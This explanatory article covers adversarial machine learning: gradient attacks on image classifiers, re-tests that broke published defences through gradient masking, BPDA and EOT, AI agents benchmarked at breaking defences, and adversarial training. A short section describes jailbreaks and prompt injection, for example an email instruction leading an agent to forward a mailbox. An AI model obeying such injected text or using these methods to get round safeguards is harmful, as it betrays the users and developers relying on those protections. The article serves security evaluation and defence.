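# Defending neural networks against adversarial inputs with the methods of computer security

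## Adversarial inputs and how security engineers judge a defence

An adversarial input is one that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. It can be a photograph with faint changes to its pixels, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one, or an email containing an instruction for the AI system that will read it. Adversarial machine learning, the study of such inputs and of defences against them, began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a filter while keeping it readable, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2018). The subject grew quickly from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that object-recognition neural networks fail on images with changes that people don't notice.

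Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by its average performance on test inputs that resemble the ones it learned from. That average is a poor guide when somebody wants the model to fail, because an attacker looks for the rare input that causes an error and then uses it repeatedly. Security engineers have dealt with opponents like this for decades, and defenders of neural networks have borrowed both their protective techniques and their way of judging whether a defence works.

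### What the models compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, $\theta$. An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, $x$, and returns a score for each class; the class with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers.

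A language model similarly takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents all enter the network as one sequence, so a sentence in a document can steer the output much as a sentence from the user can.

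For a classifier $f$ that labels an image $x$ correctly as $y$, an adversarial example is an altered image $x + \delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. Researchers most often use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and it allows a bigger change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific one.

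The limit $\varepsilon$ stands in for a condition that nobody knows how to write down, that a person would still see the same thing. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, proposed directly requiring that the altered input get the label the attacker wants while the behaviour "we care about" stays the same. For malware, that behaviour is what the program does when it runs, and the altered file may otherwise look nothing like the original. Evans also called the distance limit a very unnatural restriction on an attacker. Researchers still use the limit because it lets them compare defences on equal terms.

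### Why a small change is enough

Take a classifier that decides by a single linear score, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with one weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise each value whose weight is positive and lower each value whose weight is negative, so that all the movements add up:

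$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the movements cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times 8/255$, or about 0.02. If a score above zero means "dog", an image that scores 0.5 loses that label under the first change but keeps it under the second, even though the two changes are the same size at every pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can move the score by up to $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Their experiments on handwritten digits supported this, using changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, which leave the digits legible. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from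 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% on the altered images. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training such a network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, as it still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. Random noise almost never points in the damaging direction, so training on it rarely includes the kind of change that causes these errors.

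Linearity does not fully explain the fragility of the neural networks people use. Many networks consist of pieces, each linear within its own region of input space, and the linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they lie in different regions, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows that a classifier with thousands of inputs can be fragile without any unusual cause, and the attacks work whatever the cause is.

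### The two standard gradient attacks

For a neural network there is no single list of weights to read the worst direction from. There is a gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The same calculation that trains a network yields it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

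$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

On a linear model this is exactly the worst change. On a network the gradient is accurate only near $x$, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

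Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection that moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and an attacker can repeat it from many such points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The attack ended at many different points, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, and likened this to cryptography, where designers assume an opponent with limited computing time. The comparison slightly overstates the evidence for machine learning, which is only a pattern in experiments, and a better search might still find a point with higher loss.

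The same caution applies to robust accuracy, the figure reported for most image defences. It is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each of them within the stated limit. Any real attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that bound.

### Who attacks whom

PGD attacks a classifier and needs the model's parameters. Other adversarial inputs come from people with different aims. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models, and sort attacks by whether they violate the availability of a system, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker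 gets round a developer's protections against harmful uses.

| Adversarial input | Who designs it | Whom it works against | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Someone who controls what the classifier sees | The classifier's operator | Evasion |
| Disguised malware | The malware's author or distributor | The owner of the computer behind the detector | Evasion |
| Jailbreak | The model's own user | The developer, and anyone the forbidden help could harm | Direct prompting, a route to misuse |
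| Prompt injection | A third party who writes a web page, email or file | The user for whom the model is working | Indirect prompt injection |

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to provide help that its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing an instruction in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a browser, because the third party may gain the use of those tools. Attacks on training data, which NIST calls poisoning, corrupt a model before anyone uses it and need different defences.

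The last two rows have no equivalent of the distance limit $\varepsilon$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so the change has to be small. But a developer who wants a model never to give certain help wants that to hold for every possible input. The defender of a language model therefore faces an attacker who can write anything, and has no agreed way to measure how much effort an attack took.

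### Threat models and the attacker who knows the design

Security engineers start by writing down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a defence works has no definite meaning. Biggio and Roli break down the attacker's abilities further for machine learning. An attacker may be able to change training data or only the inputs to a finished model, and the application adds further constraints. For example, someone who alters malware must keep it working.

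Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model's internals, in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and grey-box attacks fall between. Real attackers often don't use sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. White-box tests are still worth running because they show how well a system resists the strongest attacker it might face.

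They also follow from a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) applies the rule to neural networks. A defence's designers must assume that the attacker knows how it works, though they may keep a limited secret if they can justify it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are an acceptable secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) says that in any convincing threat model, the attacker must at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to send queries.

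Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives two reasons why keeping a commercial model's parameters secret protects it less than it seems to. First, an insider can leak the model, or the owner of a device it runs on can extract it. Second, an attacker who can only query the model can train a substitute on its answers, use gradients to find inputs that fool the substitute, and send those inputs to the original. Many of them also fool the original, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

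### Testing with an adaptive attack

If the attacker knows the defence, a fair test has to use an attack that takes the defence into account. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat that particular defence. Evans's slides describe a detector, built by Evans's group, that compares a classifier's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies and flags the image if they differ too much. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of adversarial examples from attacks that ignored the detector. False positives, harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks or flags, stayed below 4%. When the group tried an adaptive attack, which looked for images that would fool the classifier without triggering the detector, some of the altered digits got through.

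Adaptive attacks had bypassed more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Usually, the original evaluation had used a weak attack, and the attack's failure was mistaken for evidence that the defence worked.

In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, listed several signs that a test of a defence is too weak. An attack with many steps should never do worse than an attack with one. If the tester removes the limit $\varepsilon$, accuracy should eventually fall to zero, because the attacker can then replace the image with a different one. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is faulty, and its results within the limit are unreliable too.

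### Design principles from 1975

Kerckhoffs's rule appears as "open design" among the principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Papernot asked what each principle would mean for machine learning. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to allow it, so a classifier would withhold its answer when its confidence is low. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access, which for a model would include checking where its inputs come from.

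The principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the access its task needs. An agent that summarises a mailbox does not need to send mail, and if it cannot send mail, an injected instruction to forward the contents to a stranger will fail. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by succeeding, so unlike a better classifier, it does not depend on recognising the attack. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a standard part of security practice, whereas simplicity and complete mediation had not been widely adopted.

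Security engineers also rely on defence in depth, the use of several different layers so that if one fails, another may still stop the attack. If their failures were independent, three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in a thousand. But an adaptive attacker can tune a single input against all three at once, so the failures may not be independent. Layers help most when they work on different principles, so that an input that defeats one is no more likely to defeat the next.

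Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" principle compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the attacker's resources, so a defence that only makes attacks harder can be worth having. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner caution that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. The two positions are compatible if the threat model specifies the attacker's resources. Ten seconds deters nobody, but a month of skilled labour will deter some attackers, and a defender who relies on that has to specify which ones.

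### What counts as broken

Near the end of the 2019 talk, Carlini compared the standards of three fields, crediting Evans. The figures are the chance that an attack succeeds, first against a system the field accepts and then against one it would call broken.

| Field | In good standing | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ (one in 4.3 billion) | $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million) |
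| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ (one in two) | $2^{0}$ (every time) |

These round numbers are illustrative, not measured. Cryptographers give up on a cipher when someone doubles an attacker's chance of breaking it, even if that chance remains hopeless in practice, because the doubling proves that the design has a flaw. In machine learning, a defence could fail half the time and still count as a success. Carlini concluded that the field stood where cryptography did before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s, well short of where cryptography was in the 1990s. Vassilev and colleagues noted in 2025 that designers can prove some cryptographic methods secure under stated conditions, but that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

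For language models, even the success rate is uncertain, because it depends on which outputs count as harmful, and researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful outputs. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so the success rate is of little use without the number of false positives.

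An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. It can mean the share of single attempts that reach the attacker's goal or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt does, and the two can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. At the systems-security rate of $2^{-32}$, a million attempts would give the attacker a chance of about 0.02%.

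## Published image defences that later attacks defeated

Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers re-tested published defences for image classifiers in batches and defeated nearly all of them. The first they defeated was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had presented in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* with some of the best results reported at the time.

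### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last step turns its raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The usual function for this is the softmax, which can include a number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Raising $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. Ordinary networks use $T = 1$.

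In distillation, the defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say $T = 100$, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. These "soft labels" carry more information than plain labels. For example, a handwritten digit might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce the soft labels, again at $T = 100$, and deploys it at $T = 1$. Other researchers had invented the procedure to compress large networks into small ones. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and reasoned that soft labels would produce a smoother network, whose output changes less when the input changes a little.

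The original tests of defensive distillation used a targeted attack that strongly alters a few pixels, chosen by their gradients. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that the attack relies on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. A follow-up note, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that distillation also reduced the success of the fast gradient sign method.

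The gradients had shrunk because the logits had grown, not because the network was smoother. Training at $T = 100$ divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, logits of that size saturate the softmax. If the top two logits differ by 500, the first class is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as the second at $T = 100$. At $T = 1$ the ratio is $e^{500}$, which leaves the second class with a probability of about $10^{-217}$. The slope of the softmax is about as small, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

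An attack can avoid the softmax by using the gradients of the logits, but the original attack failed with these gradients too. It gave equal weight to every change in a logit, even when the probability of that class stayed practically zero.

Carlini and Wagner's main repair to the attack was to divide the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the rescaled network gives every image the same label as the defended one, and any adversarial example for the rescaled network also works on the defended one. With this and two smaller adjustments, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the defended network and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the adjusted attack succeeded on 86%. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distillation, but the results give no sign that distillation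 helped.

The pair followed this with stronger attacks that needed no knowledge of the temperature trick. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described three, one for each of three ways of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded every time on distilled and ordinary networks alike. Instead of fixing a limit $\varepsilon$, they look for the smallest change that works, by maximising

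$$L(x', y) - \lambda \, \|x' - x\| ,$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The paper also offered a cheap check for future defences: make adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassifies with high confidence, and see whether they fool the defended one. They fooled distilled networks.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Some defenders left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject suspicious images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten published detectors they examined, using attacks written to evade them. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defence at that time came with a test against such adaptive attacks.

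*The Odds are Odd*, a detector from 2019, shows why this approach is fragile. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift more than they would for a normal image. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but the attacks it was tested on leave recognisable traces. PGD tries to maximise the loss, so the network classifies its images with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that seek the smallest change stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the label back.

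An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a change to the attacked image that would give it the same logits as the ordinary one. The detector caught only 17% of the results, and a version with ten sources of noise, which needed far more computation, caught 10%. When the attack also took the noise into account, all of the adversarial images still fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of them, so it flagged harmless images more often than adversarial ones.

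### How a defence hides the gradient

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A simpler example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels, which lie 17/255 apart. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, which is also zero, so the image never moves from its starting point. A tester who sees the attack fail may then report that the classifier is robust.

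Yet the rounding takes almost nothing away from the attacker except a way to find out which direction to push each pixel. If the attacker pushes a pixel value by 8/255 in a chosen direction, there is an 8 in 17 chance that it crosses a step, which changes the value the classifier sees by 17/255. Averaged over many pixels, the change is still 8/255.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner supplied one in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, under the name backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write the defended classifier as $c(p(x))$, where $p$ is the rounding or other preprocessing and $c$ is the network behind it. The tester computes the output with the real $p$. To get the gradient, the tester pretends that $p$ returned its input unchanged:

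$$\nabla_x L\big(c(p(x)), y\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(c(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = p(x)} .$$

The approximation is good when $p(x)$ is close to $x$. It usually is, because a preprocessor that greatly changed the image would also make the classifier much less accurate on harmless images. When $p$ does change the image greatly, the tester needs a different smooth function that approximates it.

Randomness hides the gradient in another way. If a defence crops the image or adds noise at random, each run gives a different gradient, and a change that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next. The remedy, called expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over $n$ runs:

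$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big) ,$$

where $r_i$ stands for the random choices on run $i$. What is peculiar to a single run tends to cancel, and the average points towards a change that works on most of them.

Both techniques still work on recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to clean the images of web-shop pages shown to an AI agent. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3% under one that used BPDA to account for it. With added noise as the defence, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so each figure could be off by about ten points, but both drops are much larger than that.

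### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on nine defences accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks but gave no proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients, some apparently without their designers noticing. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially, leaving 55%. The two defences that did not mask gradients used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns. The stronger of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

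Only about a third of the 2018 defences had faced an adaptive attack before publication. In 2019 several of the people involved in the breaks, and some who had built defences, described how to run such a test in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The paper advises designers to state a precise threat model, report accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, and release their code and trained models so that others can test the defence. The main result should come from an adaptive attack, which should use a smooth substitute for any part that has no useful gradient, average over any randomness, and run until extra steps stop lowering the accuracy. Testers should also try attacks of a different type, including at least one that uses no gradients, and plot accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

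The guide also lists results that should make a tester distrust the test. A black-box attack should never beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and can ignore anything extra. The gradients are misleading if a black-box attack does win, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Raising $\varepsilon$ should never help the defence, since the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

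### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. To find out whether that had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that covered different ideas from recent meetings of three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They got past every one. They had contacted the designers beforehand, and twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

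Eight of the thirteen defences can be compared by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the new attack. A perturbation limit of 0.031 is the commonly used 8/255, rounded.

| Defence | What it does | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy in earlier test | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
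| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images at random | 0.031 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class on attacks | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 0.031 | 50% | 32% |
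| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class around a fixed point | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 0.031 | 13.5% (at 0.1) | 1.5% |

The other five included two detectors, *The Odds are Odd* and *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. The second detector's classifier fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught none of the attacks. A third defence used generative models to measure how well an image fitted each class, and on CIFAR-10 the new attack succeeded every time. The fourth compressed images to undo attacks that alter only a few pixels. Its reported accuracy was over 75% on handwritten digits with up to 55 pixels changed, but the attackers typically needed to change 14.8, about as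 many as for an undefended network. The last defence detected attacks on speech recognition. To defeat it, attackers had to change the sound slightly more, by 46 units instead of 41 on a scale of 65,536.

Three defences in the table kept a good part of their accuracy, but all three contained adversarial training, and it is doubtful that they added anything to it. The network inside the Mixup defence scored 42.5% without the blending and 43.9% with it. ME-Net scored 32%, while the same type of network reaches 40% or more through adversarial training alone. The asymmetrical version scored 37%, which is also lower than standard adversarial training achieves. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these losses occur because a defence that hides gradients also hides them from the attack used in training, so the network trains on weak examples.

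Several of the published tests contained the warning signs from 2019. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier's true accuracy could be that high. A chain of logarithms and exponentials had made the gradient numerically unstable, and removing it left the networks open to attack. Against the defence in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, two versions of PGD whose success rates normally differ by a few percentage points succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The designers had left the sign function out of their own PGD code, so the attack hardly changed the image when the classifier was confident.

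Ensemble diversity looked more robust than it was because its designers stopped the attack after ten steps, not because it masked gradients. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

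Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, since the design was simple and its inventors had written a sensible adaptive attack. However, that attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, which wasted part of its allowed change, because an image only has to satisfy the detector for the class that the classifier assigns to it. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time and kept the best result. This cut accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% in another, with 5% of harmless images rejected.

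### One defence from start to finish

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose, so it makes a clear test of whether masking can ever be enough. A layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers. The usual activation function sets the negative ones to zero and passes on the rest. This defence passes on only the $k$ largest and sets everything else to zero. In the strongest version, it keeps a tenth of them.

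If a layer outputs 3.00, 2.99 and 0.50, and $k = 1$, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 0. If a faint change to the image then raises the second number by 0.02, the next layer receives 0, 3.01, 0, which is a completely different signal. With thousands of such numbers in many layers, the loss jumps repeatedly as the image changes. The gradient at any point describes only the small flat region around that point, not the jumps at the region's edge.

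The designers reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 13.1% for a normally trained network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. They knew that gradient attacks would work poorly against the defence, so they also tested it with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ a lot internally. Examples carried over from one to the other usually succeed less than half the time, so this test can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. The designers had also left out attacks that query the defended network directly, and had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats.

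The re-examination began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss swung up and down without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Next, the team plotted the loss along a random direction from an image, over changes of up to 0.1%. Even within that tiny range it stayed level, jumped, and stayed level again. This explained why the gradient was no guide, and it also suggested a remedy, because a jagged surface can still have an overall slope. If $\delta$ is random noise, the average

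$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x + \delta), y)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

changes gradually with $x$ even though $L$ jumps.

The final attack estimated this overall slope from 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with $\sigma$ equal to 8/255, and took 100 steps along it. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore removed the protection that adversarial training would have given by itself. It did increase the computation the attack needed, to about two million evaluations of the network per image, but this is small compared with the computation needed to train the network.

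Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no attack could serve as a standard test, since for any attack one can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks released in 2020, only partly defeated two of the defences Tramèr's team had broken completely. The team wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning by hand. Their tools were all well known by then, and they spent most of their effort reading the code, guessing which part mattered and choosing what the attack should optimise.

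### AI agents as attackers

According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, which extended this kind of re-testing to language-model defences in 2025, people usually break image defences by writing and running code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI agent could do this instead. Their benchmark gives the agent a defence's source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a limit $\varepsilon$, 1,000 images and, optionally, the paper that proposed the defence. The agent may use any method to alter the images, but the altered versions must stay within the limit. Grading only requires running the classifier on the results. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

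The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences in two groups. For the first group, the team searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of that code still did not run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other 24 come from a Google course on testing robustness, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be as short and clear as possible. The team compares this second group to "capture the flag" exercises, the puzzles that security professionals train on.

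The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, both from Anthropic, broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the research implementations and Opus broke 30%. A benchmark made only of exercises would have missed most of this difference. The 37% figure slightly understates the agents' ability, because some defences use adversarial training and may keep more than half their accuracy even against a perfect attacker.

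In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) divided the task into four steps and recorded how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got on each of the 51 research implementations. It ran the defence in a usable form for 31, obtained gradients for 22, and succeeded with a single-step attack on 13 and a full multi-step attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first step, before it tried to compute a gradient. Research code often alters images with long custom routines that are hard to convert into a form an attack can use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

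The later failures came from gradient masking. When part of a defence had no gradient and no obvious smooth substitute, the agents usually couldn't proceed. In one case, an agent invented a gradient that just added up the pixel values, which gives no information about how to fool the classifier. When a masked gradient misdirected the attack, the agents never found the right fix. Giving them the paper that had already broken a defence didn't help much, so remembering published attacks can't explain much of their success. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

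These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. In March 2026, the newest model in the public record of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no score for a 2026 model seems to have appeared since. Agents have improved greatly at related work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote and refined white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining ideas from them. These agents started from working attack code, so they skipped the steps where the 2025 agents most often failed. Still, the result suggests that agents can now do much of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for people.

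## Training image classifiers against attacks made during training

Most of the defences that kept a useful share of their accuracy in the re-tests of 2018 and 2020 used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017 by defining the problem it is meant to solve.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the limit $\varepsilon$, and looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average small:

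$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The formula limits which changes the attacker can make, but not how the attacker finds them. So if the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image causes a high loss, whatever attack is used.

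Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD, the many-step gradient attack, stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against the current network, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ on the attacked images, and adjust $\theta$ to lower that loss.
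4. Throw the attacked images away and start again with the next batch and the new $\theta$.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because these networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

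Stored attacks would lose most of their effect during training, because an attack exploits the mistakes of one particular network and training removes those mistakes. The attacks therefore have to be recomputed as the network changes, although computing them once and storing them would take much less computation. In Mądry's experiments, the finished network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy was barely lower, at 86.0%, on images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy, but it fell to 45.8% when PGD attacked the finished network itself with 20 steps. Other researchers had proposed training on attacks borrowed from similar networks, but PGD reliably fooled the resulting networks.

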